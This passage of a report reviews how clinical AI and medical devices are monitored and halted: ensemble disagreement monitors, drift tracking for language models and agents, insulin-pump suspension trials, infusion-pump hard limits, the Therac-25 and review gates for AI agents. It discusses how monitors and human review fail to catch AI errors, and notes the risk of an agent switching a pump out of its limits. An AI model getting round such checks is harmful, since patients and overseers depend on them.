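When all five agreed with the commercial AI, it was wrong on 8.5% of scans, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed. Disagreement therefore signals a higher risk of error, but all five agreed with the commercial AI on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). These scans mostly showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. In 117 of the 138, the commercial AI had apparently missed a bleed. Extra reviewers help least with cases that everyone finds hard, as is also true when two physicians read the same chart.

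In practice the system would warn radiologists about fewer errors than the table suggests, because disagreement from one model is not enough to trigger a warning. At least three of the five models had to disagree if the commercial AI reported a bleed, and all five had to disagree if it reported none. Stricter rules limit false alarms, which matter more when bleeds are rare. For scans that the AI called clear, warnings improved accuracy by 3.4% and caused false alarms in 1.1% of cases if 30% of patients had a bleed. If only 5% did, the improvement shrank to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. These gains also depend on radiologists correcting the errors they are warned about.

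The monitoring model escalates single cases to a radiologist and leaves the AI running. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the rate of agreement over time, which a circuit breaker could measure without waiting for diagnoses. But a new scanner might mislead all six models in the same way and leave their agreement unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* notes that uncertainty is only one part of oversight, because flawed data and poor images can also undermine a model.

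Hospitals can also check a brain-bleed tool against the radiologist's report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) uses language models to extract diagnoses from these reports, which could spare hospitals much of the manual checking that makes monitoring expensive. The reports are available much sooner than most patient outcomes. However, a radiologist who saw the tool's output may have repeated its mistake, and the comparison would then count that mistake as a success.

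### Monitoring language models and agents

Language models are harder to monitor than sepsis models, whose scores a hospital can later compare with diagnoses. The same language model might summarise hospital stays and draft patient instructions, and each text can be wrong in many ways. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that the usual idea of drift does not fully apply to language models, because a general-purpose model's training data never matched any hospital's patients.

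It proposes monitoring the abilities that several tools share, such as summarising, instead of each tool separately. Suppose a hospital uses one language model in three tools and checks 100 texts a week from each. An update then raises the share of texts that omit an important symptom from 1% to 2%. Over four weeks, the hospital would expect to find eight omissions in each tool instead of four, but without a fault it would still find eight or more in about one in 20 such periods. Across all three tools, it would expect 24 omissions instead of 12, and 24 or more would occur by chance in only about one in 700 periods. Pooling helps only if the fault affects all three tools, since if it affects one, results from the other two dilute the increase.

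Stanford Health Care monitors both older models and language models. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for checking whether a system is running properly, remains accurate, and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. Naming who must act addresses a common weakness of dashboards, which can show a problem that nobody is assigned to fix. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may cost too much for hospitals with fewer resources.

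Stanford launched ChatEHR, a language-model tool, in its medical records system in summer 2025. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* concludes that benchmark tests are not enough to monitor such a tool, because clinicians decide what to ask it. A fixed set of test questions can still detect that an update has changed the model, but it cannot measure how well the tool answers questions outside that set.

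When a hospital uses agents, it must monitor their actions as well as their outputs. Those actions are easy to count, but evidence is lacking that triggers based on them work in hospitals. In their review, El Arab and colleagues classed the studies of language models' diagnostic reasoning as pre-deployment safety tests, not as evidence about monitoring in live use.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for drift and system stability and the hospital responsible for the safety of clinical workflows, and warns that neither may have access to the other's data. If a developer saw that its model's answers had changed, it might not know whether patients were affected, and the hospital might see more mistakes without knowing about the change.

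### Has a preset limit ever suspended a hospital's model?

There appears to be no published case of a preset limit automatically suspending a clinical model in a hospital. Hospitals may have had such suspensions without publishing them, and ordinary software safeguards may stop a model that receives no data. In the published suspensions and corrections, people noticed a problem and decided what to do.

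The closest example in live use is COMPOSER, a sepsis model that its team monitored against preset limits. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a fall below those limits prompted retraining rather than a shutdown. Other recent papers recommend suspension, though their recommendations aren't evidence that any hospital has tried it. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for separate warning and stop thresholds, with a temporary suspension if safety is at risk. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing or its performance leaves a set range.

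*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed automatic rules. Its software controls whether a retrained model may replace the current one and raises a separate alarm if the current model appears to be at risk. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, the software rejected any new version that detected fewer than 65% of cases and called for clinical review if detection fell more than 1.5 percentage points below a fixed reference. When the researchers corrupted the data for 25,000 patients, detection fell to 43%, and the software rejected the new version and raised the alarm.

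The researchers designed the fault to trigger the rules, so that result shows only that the rules work as written. A second test used real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the software always detected data from the other hospital and raised no false alarms on data from the original one. But two hospitals probably differ more than one hospital does from month to month, and a unit that admits 50 patients a week would need ten weeks to collect 500. The software detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change in what those inputs mean, which is how Finlayson and colleagues explain the failure at Michigan. It also only raises an alarm, so a person still has to switch the model off.

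Many hospitals are not yet equipped to use automatic limits. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not continuously check for drift. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It advises them to at least set thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep a tool. Crossing a threshold would then, in effect, automatically convene a committee like Michigan's.

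How urgently clinical models need monitoring depends partly on how often they get worse, and the figure cited for this is easy to misread. The paper on checking brain-bleed tools with language models cites research that over 90% of AI models can get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces a figure of 91% to a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, and cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline.

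Most of the research on monitoring is retrospective or simulated. The Toronto researchers replayed old records, Fang and colleagues used a collection of existing scans, and Afdideh and colleagues used public datasets. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. A minority of those studies monitored a model in live use. Most of the evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it concerned radiology. They also found almost no trials of monitoring systems themselves, so nobody has shown that patients fare better in hospitals that monitor their models.

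The few live studies found faults, many of them mundane. According to El Arab and colleagues' summary, Cook and colleagues found scans that never reached the right algorithm, and Rohren and colleagues linked false alarms to the make of scanner. The responses included changing the routing rules, troubleshooting and replacing a model. Shutting down the AI over a misrouted scan would have been excessive, but a simple count of scans sent and results received could have revealed the error the same day.

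## Automatic cut-offs in insulin pumps, infusion pumps and radiotherapy

Hospitals have published almost nothing on what happens to patients when a preset limit stops an AI model. Other medical devices have had automatic cut-offs for much longer, and researchers have recorded their benefits and failures. Most of these cut-offs use fixed rules or simple formulas rather than machine learning.

### How an insulin pump stops itself

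People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An insulin pump delivers it under the skin as a steady background flow, with extra doses for meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma or death. Too little can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A cut-off that stops insulin to protect against hypoglycaemia can therefore cause ketoacidosis if it lasts too long.

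With threshold suspension, an insulin pump stops delivery when a body-worn glucose sensor reads at or below a preset limit. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a warning sounds, and if the user does not respond, the pump suspends background insulin for up to two hours, then resumes it at the programmed rate.

A pump that stops insulin only when glucose falls below a threshold can act late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. Predictive suspension stops the insulin based on a forecast. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes a Tandem Diabetes Care pump that uses simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to recent readings, to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. The pump stops the insulin if the prediction is below 80 mg/dL or the current reading is below 70. If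 a user's glucose is 110 and falling by 1.2 a minute, the pump predicts 74 and stops at once, whereas a pump with a threshold of 70 would wait another 33 minutes. Tandem's pump resumes when glucose starts to rise, or after two hours at most.

An insulin pump suspends delivery because the patient's glucose is low. Unlike a faulty AI system, it usually has no fault to find before it restarts. The two-hour cap on suspension keeps a patient who sleeps through the alarm from going without insulin until morning.

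### A randomised trial of the cut-off

In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested threshold suspension in the ASPIRE In-Home trial. They recruited 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had had at least two night-time lows during a preliminary two-week period. For three months, all participants wore glucose sensors, while 121 used a pump with threshold suspension, initially set at 70 mg/dL, and 126 used a similar pump without it.

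The group with the cut-off had 1.5 night-time lows per person per week, compared with 2.2 in the other group. The average low was also 37.5% smaller, measured by how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL and for how long. Together, these differences imply that total exposure to low glucose at night was about 57% lower with the cut-off.

Average glucose hardly changed. The researchers tracked it with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects glucose over the previous two to three months. The groups' changes differed by 0.05 percentage points. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.15, well below the rise of 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

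Four people had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and all four were in the group without the cut-off. If the cut-off made no difference, that split would still occur about one time in 15, so the trial is much stronger evidence about glucose readings than about severe hypoglycaemia. Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis.

Half of the night-time suspensions ended within 12 minutes, but a fifth lasted the full two hours. The table shows sensor readings after 1,438 of these two-hour suspensions.

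| | Below 70 mg/dL | 70–200 mg/dL | Above 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| When insulin resumed | 33.1% | 64.8% | 2.2% |
| Two hours later | 3.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% |

A third of the glucose readings were still low after two hours without background insulin, which shows that stopping insulin can take a long time to work. Two hours after delivery resumed, a quarter of the readings were high. Some patients may have eaten to treat the low glucose, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

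The trial also used the same type of sensor to trigger the pump and to measure the result. If a sensor read too high, the pump would not stop and the researchers would not count the low blood sugar. Patients knew which pump they had. Medtronic, the manufacturer, funded the trial and employed three of its authors. Because the researchers chose people prone to night-time lows, others would probably benefit less.

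*Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* identified 11 studies of threshold or predictive suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and gave other support to three more. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* concludes that threshold suspension reduced hypoglycaemia while glucose control stayed stable.

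### When an automated pump hands back control

Newer systems, often called artificial pancreas systems, raise and lower the insulin flow throughout the day. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, which pooled randomised trials, found that they reduced time with low glucose by about 20 minutes a day and time with high glucose by about two hours. A simple cut-off cannot reduce time with high glucose, because it can only withhold insulin.

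These systems need current glucose readings, so they leave automatic mode if the sensor expires, fails or loses its connection for long enough. The pump then typically returns to a preset background rate. The user has to check glucose with a finger-prick test, decide whether to take extra insulin or eat, and replace or reconnect the sensor.

In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 people used an automated system for 12 days each. The system ran in automatic mode 90.2% of the time, so it was out of that mode for an average of more than two hours a day. Sensor readings were available 91.6% of the time, so missing readings could account for most of the time outside automatic mode.

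This fallback needs no extra staff, since users already know how to manage their diabetes with an ordinary pump. But it is less safe than automatic mode, because a preset rate does not adjust when the user exercises or falls ill.

### A phone app that stopped the insulin

In February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that lets users view their pump's data and control some of its functions. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the app could repeatedly crash and restart. This cycle caused so much Bluetooth communication that it could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down sooner than users expected.

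By 15 April 2024, the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app, so there was about one reported injury for every 380 copies. The true rate could be higher, because people do not report every injury. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

Tandem wrote to customers on 26 March, six weeks after the release, and told them to update the app, charge the pump before bed and always carry backup supplies for delivering insulin. The update did not fully solve the problem. In August, Tandem warned that batteries were still draining and released another version, and in October, according to the FDA, it told customers to delete and reinstall that version.

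A threshold suspension stops insulin delivery when glucose is low and ends within two hours. A dead battery can stop delivery when glucose is already high, and delivery does not resume until the user acts. Whether it is safe to stop the pump therefore depends on the patient's condition and on how long the pump stays off.

### Limits that nurses can override

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a rate a nurse programs. A "smart" pump first compares the dose with a drug library, a list of limits chosen by the hospital. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not deliver it while the nurse is using the library.

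*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses overrode 93% of soft-limit alerts and 98% of alerts about a large change in the infusion rate. All the authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

Hard limits accounted for about 7% of the alerts but 68% of the "good catches", the study's term for alerts that led a nurse to reprogram the pump. This comparison favors hard limits because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch. A nurse who reaches a hard limit can instead leave the drug library and run the pump in basic mode, which has no dose limits. About 4% of all infusions ran in basic mode, though the study does not report how many of these followed a hard-limit alert.

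Melton, Timmons and colleagues studied one intensive care unit for newborns in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (2019). Over three years, hard limits blocked 160 attempts to program a dose above the maximum, including one at 29 times the maximum. They checked 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing before an urgent infusion.

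Nurses in the unit overrode 79% of warnings about exceeding a soft maximum. They responded to the other 21% by cancelling or reprogramming 2,093 infusions. Soft limits prompted far more changes than hard limits did, although many of the doses involved were only slightly above the usual range. The warnings also clustered, with a single patient accounting for 75% of them in one month. A nurse who has dismissed dozens of warnings about one baby's necessary pain relief may dismiss the next one without reading it.

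Neither study measured harm to patients, and many programming errors cause none. AHRQ summarises a study in which observers found at least one error in 60% of infusions given with smart pumps, but harm was rare. The number of good catches therefore cannot be used to calculate how many injuries were prevented, although some of the blocked doses, such as fentanyl and insulin at several times the maximum, could plainly have injured a newborn.

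*Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, a review of 46 studies, concludes that smart pumps reduce programming errors without eliminating them, and recommends more hard limits. Only two of the studies were of high quality. More hard limits would help for drugs with a dose that no patient should ever receive, but many drugs have no such clear maximum. In the newborn unit, 40% of the drugs and fluids in the library had no hard maximum. A limit close to the usual range would block doses that some patients need and lead nurses to use basic mode, while a much higher limit would allow a threefold overdose. Dose limits also cannot detect a normal dose of the wrong drug.

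### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because equipment in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer, AECL, left most of these checks on the Therac-25 to software.

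On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. Leveson and Turner explain that the software moved the turntable to the electron position but kept beam settings meant for X-rays. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

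The machine stopped itself only after the overdose. It displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a falsely low dose of 6 of the 202 units requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she learned something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door. He died of complications five months later. Another patient at the same clinic received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

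Operators routinely pressed "P" after a stop because the stops had usually been harmless. They could do so up to five times before they had to reset the machine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could not continue by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A full stop might have spared the patient in Tyler the second burst of radiation, though not the first.

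The Therac-20's software contained the same error that killed patients on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 often blew its fuses, and Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to the way they edited entries on the screen. The machine's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

In February 1987, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using it for routine treatment. The agency also called for a hardware interlock on the turntable, because it doubted that anyone could find every software fault. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL also added a circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson notes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls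 them.

### What carries over to clinical AI

Threshold suspension works because the sensor measures the danger itself every few minutes, clinicians know roughly when low glucose becomes dangerous, and a patient with low glucose can safely go without background insulin for a while. Clinical AI systems vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| AI task | Fast, direct measurement | Known danger limit | Tolerable fallback |
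|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting insulin | Glucose, every few minutes | Yes | A preset rate, if the user can check glucose |
| Drafting a prescription | The dose, before the patient takes it | For many drugs, but not for every patient | A physician writes it, if one is available |
| Warning of sepsis | None, because outcomes arrive late and treatment changes them | No | Ordinary observation by nurses |

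Hard dose limits carry over most directly to clinical AI. A clinic can block an AI-drafted dose above a fixed maximum without knowing why the AI proposed it. Experience with the Therac-20 suggests this check should be separate from the AI system, so that one fault cannot disable both. If an AI agent programs an infusion pump, the pump's own hard limits can serve as the separate check, as long as the agent cannot switch the pump to basic mode.

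The rules for restarting these devices also apply to clinical AI. An insulin pump can restart on its own because the glucose readings show whether the danger has passed. The Therac-25's operators had no reliable reading of the dose, yet they could restart the machine with one key. A hospital would repeat this arrangement if it let staff clear an AI system's error message without finding the cause, especially if most earlier messages had been harmless.

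The insulin trials do not show that a breaker on a sepsis model or a diagnostic system would help patients. Stopping insulin helps because the insulin is the immediate cause of the danger, but a patient with sepsis still needs treatment after the model is switched off. Many AI errors, such as drafting propranolol for the man with asthma, also cross no measurable limit that could trigger a breaker.

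## Approval and stop rules in the supply of medicines

The dose limits on an infusion pump act seconds before a drug enters a vein, while factories, wholesalers and pharmacies make decisions days or months earlier. Those earlier decisions leave more time to catch a mistake, but a single mistake can affect thousands of patients.

### Who releases a batch

In the European Union, a manufacturer may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person certifies it. This named specialist, whose training is specified by law, confirms that the factory made and checked the batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. Certification is a full approval gate, but the Qualified Person relies largely on the factory's records and does not usually repeat the tests.

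Those records may now come from AI. Suppose a batch of 100,000 vials contains 500 cracked ones, and an AI camera system misses 50 of them. The Qualified Person sees that the system rejected 450 vials, just as a perfect system would if only 450 were cracked. Even a careful Qualified Person would therefore release the 50 cracked vials. The factory could run vials with known cracks through the system and report how many it caught, so that the Qualified Person can judge how often it misses them.

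A released batch often spends weeks in warehouses and on shelves, so the manufacturer may be able to recall it before most patients use it. But if bacteria get in through cracks in the containers, patients in many hospitals may fall ill before anyone connects the cases.

### The EU's draft rules for AI in drug factories

Draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, would add the first section on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It concerns uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as automatically accepting or rejecting a product. According to the compliance site Qvents, it applies only to models that do not keep learning during use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft kept adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, out of critical uses, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.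 European Pharmaceutical Review reported that language models could be used in non-critical work under the draft, with a trained person responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

A manufacturer can test a static, predictable model once and expect it to keep behaving as tested, and engineers can reproduce its faults. But such a model can also make the same mistake every time. According to GMP Publishing, many respondents to the consultation opposed banning particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and its risk.

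The draft also covers models that only inform a person's decision. If a manufacturer has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision, it must keep records of the review and monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Monitoring reviewers is essential because letting review replace testing is dangerous if they miss most errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not include a comparable duty to measure how well overseers perform.

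Europe's Annex 22 does not appear to have a final text yet. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, according to its meeting notes (EMA, 2026). It held a workshop in June and July while reconsidering the draft's exclusion of language models. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft.

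In an April 2026 warning letter, the US FDA applied its existing manufacturing rules to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA told the company that its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

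The letter does not specify how much review is enough. National Law Review suggests that companies would have more reason to innovate if they could review a tool less as it proved more reliable. Without such a rule, quality staff who could be blamed for a violation have little reason to reduce review. Requiring a person to clear every output also does not ensure that they would notice a wrong specification.

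### Testing the reviewer as well as the AI

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) is a drug development framework for validating AI agents that help plan and run clinical trials. Most of the team works for AstraZeneca, the trial company IQVIA or the chip maker NVIDIA. The framework treats human review as a control that a company has to test and that can fail, for instance because of automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval gate.

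The framework first scores an agent's risk as if nobody reviewed its work. A base score from 1 to 10 reflects how independently the agent acts. Three multipliers then raise the score if the agent's actions are hard to reverse, its reasoning is hard to inspect, or patients could be affected. The table shows the four worked examples, with the multipliers in that order.

| Agent's task | Calculation | Risk level | Level with smaller multipliers |
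|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse disease and treatment patterns | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | Moderate |
| Rank possible trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Forecast enrolment and suggest remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Moderate |
| Compare trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | High |

All four tasks include human approval, and none gets a lower initial score for it. This prevents a company from declaring an agent low-risk because of a review that may not work. The levels are less reliable, because Burugupalli and colleagues chose the multipliers for illustration, and three of the four tasks drop a level when the multipliers are smaller.

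Under the framework, review is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. In the example of the agent that ranks trial sites, one component correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrolment, but the agent loses the data on current capacity when it passes the results to the next component. The ranking still looks sensible, so a manager who sees nothing else will probably approve it. A gate before the agent retrieves the data would not help either, because the fault would not have happened yet.

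Burugupalli and colleagues' criteria suggest a way to test reviewers, though they give no detailed protocol. A company could prepare 40 faulty rankings, 20 with an error visible in the ranking and 20 with an error in an earlier step, and mix them with sound ones. Managers would review them on the usual screen, in the usual time. If they caught 18 of the visible errors and four of the hidden ones, the overall catch rate would be 55%, but the breakdown would show that the screen needs to display the earlier steps. The company could then change the screen and repeat the test with new cases, using the sound rankings to check whether the extra detail led managers to override more correct rankings. A separate exercise would check that managers can pause or stop the agent partway through a task.

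Such tests seem to be rare. Of the 113 sources the team reviewed, 90 dealt with human interaction and governance, but only five addressed the limits of an agent's autonomy and its approval gates as a validation problem.

The framework is also untested. The team plans a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The evaluation may measure whether assessors agree on an agent's risk level, how long validation takes, and how many known types of failure the validation finds. The team does not plan to measure the share of an agent's errors that reviewers catch in daily work, so even a good result would leave the value of the approval gates uncertain.

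### Ordering stock

Hospitals and wholesalers also have to decide how much of each medicine to buy. If an AI system places the orders, a hard stop on maximum quantity can block an order for 10,000 vials when the hospital needs 1,000. It cannot detect an order that is too small, which is the more dangerous mistake for patients.

Suppose a hospital uses 100 vials of an antibiotic a day and holds 1,000. The AI underestimates demand and orders only 60 a day, so the stock falls by 40 a day and would run out after 25 days. A circuit breaker set at 500 vials trips on the 13th day and hands ordering back to staff. If they can get a delivery within three days, no patient misses a dose, but if the supplier needs three weeks, the hospital runs out more than a week before the delivery arrives. The right limit therefore depends on how long a delivery takes.

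A circuit breaker suits medicine ordering for much the same reasons it suits insulin delivery, and staff can order by hand if it trips. The breaker fails if the stock count is wrong, for example because it includes expired vials. It also misses an order for the right number of vials of the wrong strength.

A stock limit cannot help decide who should receive a scarce medicine, because the total is the same whichever patients get it. An approval gate makes more sense for that decision than for hundreds of routine orders, which a busy pharmacist would soon be tempted to approve without reading.

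### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

Before a patient collects a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, studied this check with 30 US pharmacists. Each compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. The AI showed every pharmacist whether features such as colour and imprint matched, and it also showed half of them a chart of its confidence. The AI normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers selected images so that it was right 79% of the time.

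| Situation | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no confidence chart | Correct with AI and confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

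Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong pills, but the evidence is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 out of 30 without it.

The other rows are based on many more decisions and suggest that the chart made pharmacists more cautious in general. If 100 of 10,000 bottles contained the wrong pills, pharmacists with good advice but no chart would miss about eight of them and send back about 80 correct bottles. With the chart, they would miss about four and send back about 580 correct ones. Lester and colleagues argue that an unnecessary check is better than a patient receiving the wrong medicine. But if each extra check took two minutes, pharmacists would spend about four hours on extra checks for each additional wrong bottle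 they caught. Busy pharmacists might respond by checking less carefully.

These pharmacists resisted wrong advice much better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier. One likely reason is that they only had to compare two pictures, so the right answer was on the screen. A quarter of the bottles also contained the wrong pills, far more than in a real pharmacy, which would have kept them alert. The images used without AI were different, so small differences between the aided and unaided results may mean little. The check covers only whether the pills match the prescription, so propranolol for the man with asthma would pass if the bottle contained propranolol.

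*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 50 pharmacists, compared advice shown from the start with advice shown only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. It reported trust but not the number of errors caught. On a 100-point scale, trust fell by an average of about 16 points after the AI made a mistake and rose by three after it was right. At the AI's normal accuracy, a pharmacist would see dozens of correct results between mistakes, enough for trust to recover before the next one.

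### Dispensing cabinets and the emergency override

On many hospital wards, nurses take medicines from a computerised cabinet that normally keeps a drug locked until a pharmacist has approved the order. Nurses can override the lock for certain drugs, because waiting for approval could harm a patient in an emergency. These cabinets follow fixed rules, but an approval gate on AI-drafted orders would need a similar emergency route.

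In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used a drug cabinet's override to look for the sedative Versed and typed "VE" (Taylor, 2023, *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*). She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. Kelman (2022), in *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, reports that such mix-ups are far from rare. According to ECRI, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has recommended since 2019 that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name. This hard stop still works when a nurse has bypassed the pharmacist, and the first five letters of "Versed" do not match "vecuronium".

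Deaths like this make up a tiny share of reported override errors. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) analysed 583 reports from Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014, 449 of them involving cabinets. More than 75% of the 583 errors reached the patient, but only two caused harm. In the most common kind of cabinet error, a nurse took out a drug that nobody had ordered for that patient. Fewer than a quarter of the reports came from intensive care units and emergency departments. Grissinger excluded cases in which the patient's condition justified the override, so the reports do not show how often nurses use it in real emergencies.

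In one report, a pharmacist noticed that a patient had orders for two long-acting opioids and put one on hold to ask about it. The patient was in pain, so the nurse overrode the hold and gave the drug. The pharmacist then found that the patient normally took a short-acting version, so the review had caught an error, but the override allowed the drug to be given.

Nurses often use the override when there is no emergency. AHRQ summarises a study of a children's emergency department in which many overrides were avoidable. Nurses also use the override because of queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows, according to the review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. Faster review by pharmacists would reduce the temptation to override, while a stricter lock alone could delay urgent treatment.

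A low override rate does not mean that the overrides were justified. Drug Topics reports that nurses in the Yale New Haven health system used the override for 0.78% of withdrawals in early fiscal 2022, and that only 32.5% of those overrides were linked to an order. That leaves about 530 overrides with no linked order per 100,000 withdrawals. Some of these patients may have had a valid spoken order that was never linked. The health system set a target of linking 75% of overrides, which would make it easier to find the drugs that nobody ordered. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, pharmacists reviewing the previous day's overrides found that a nurse had misread a comment as an order for warfarin, a blood thinner. The patient had already received the drug, but the pharmacists could stop the mistake from being repeated.

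Even when nurses wait for approval, cabinets may do little to prevent the most harmful errors. *Prevalence and solving strategies of drug-related problems in adult psychiatric inpatients* describes a study in which the share of doses given with an error fell from 8.9% to 7.2% after a psychiatric ward installed a cabinet. The change was not statistically significant, and errors that could have harmed a patient did not become less common. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* cites a similar finding and offers an explanation. Most of the potentially harmful errors in its own observations involved giving a drug at the wrong rate or by the wrong route, which happens after the nurse has taken the drug out of the cabinet.

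## What incident reports show

Hospitals, manufacturers and patients also file reports when something goes wrong with an AI system. A detailed report can trace a single error from the software to the patient, which averages from trials and monitoring studies can't do. But most reports are brief, and many come from companies with an interest in how the error is explained.

### The FDA's adverse-event database

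MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, covers all medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Clinicians and patients can also send reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* notes that the device naming system has no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand.

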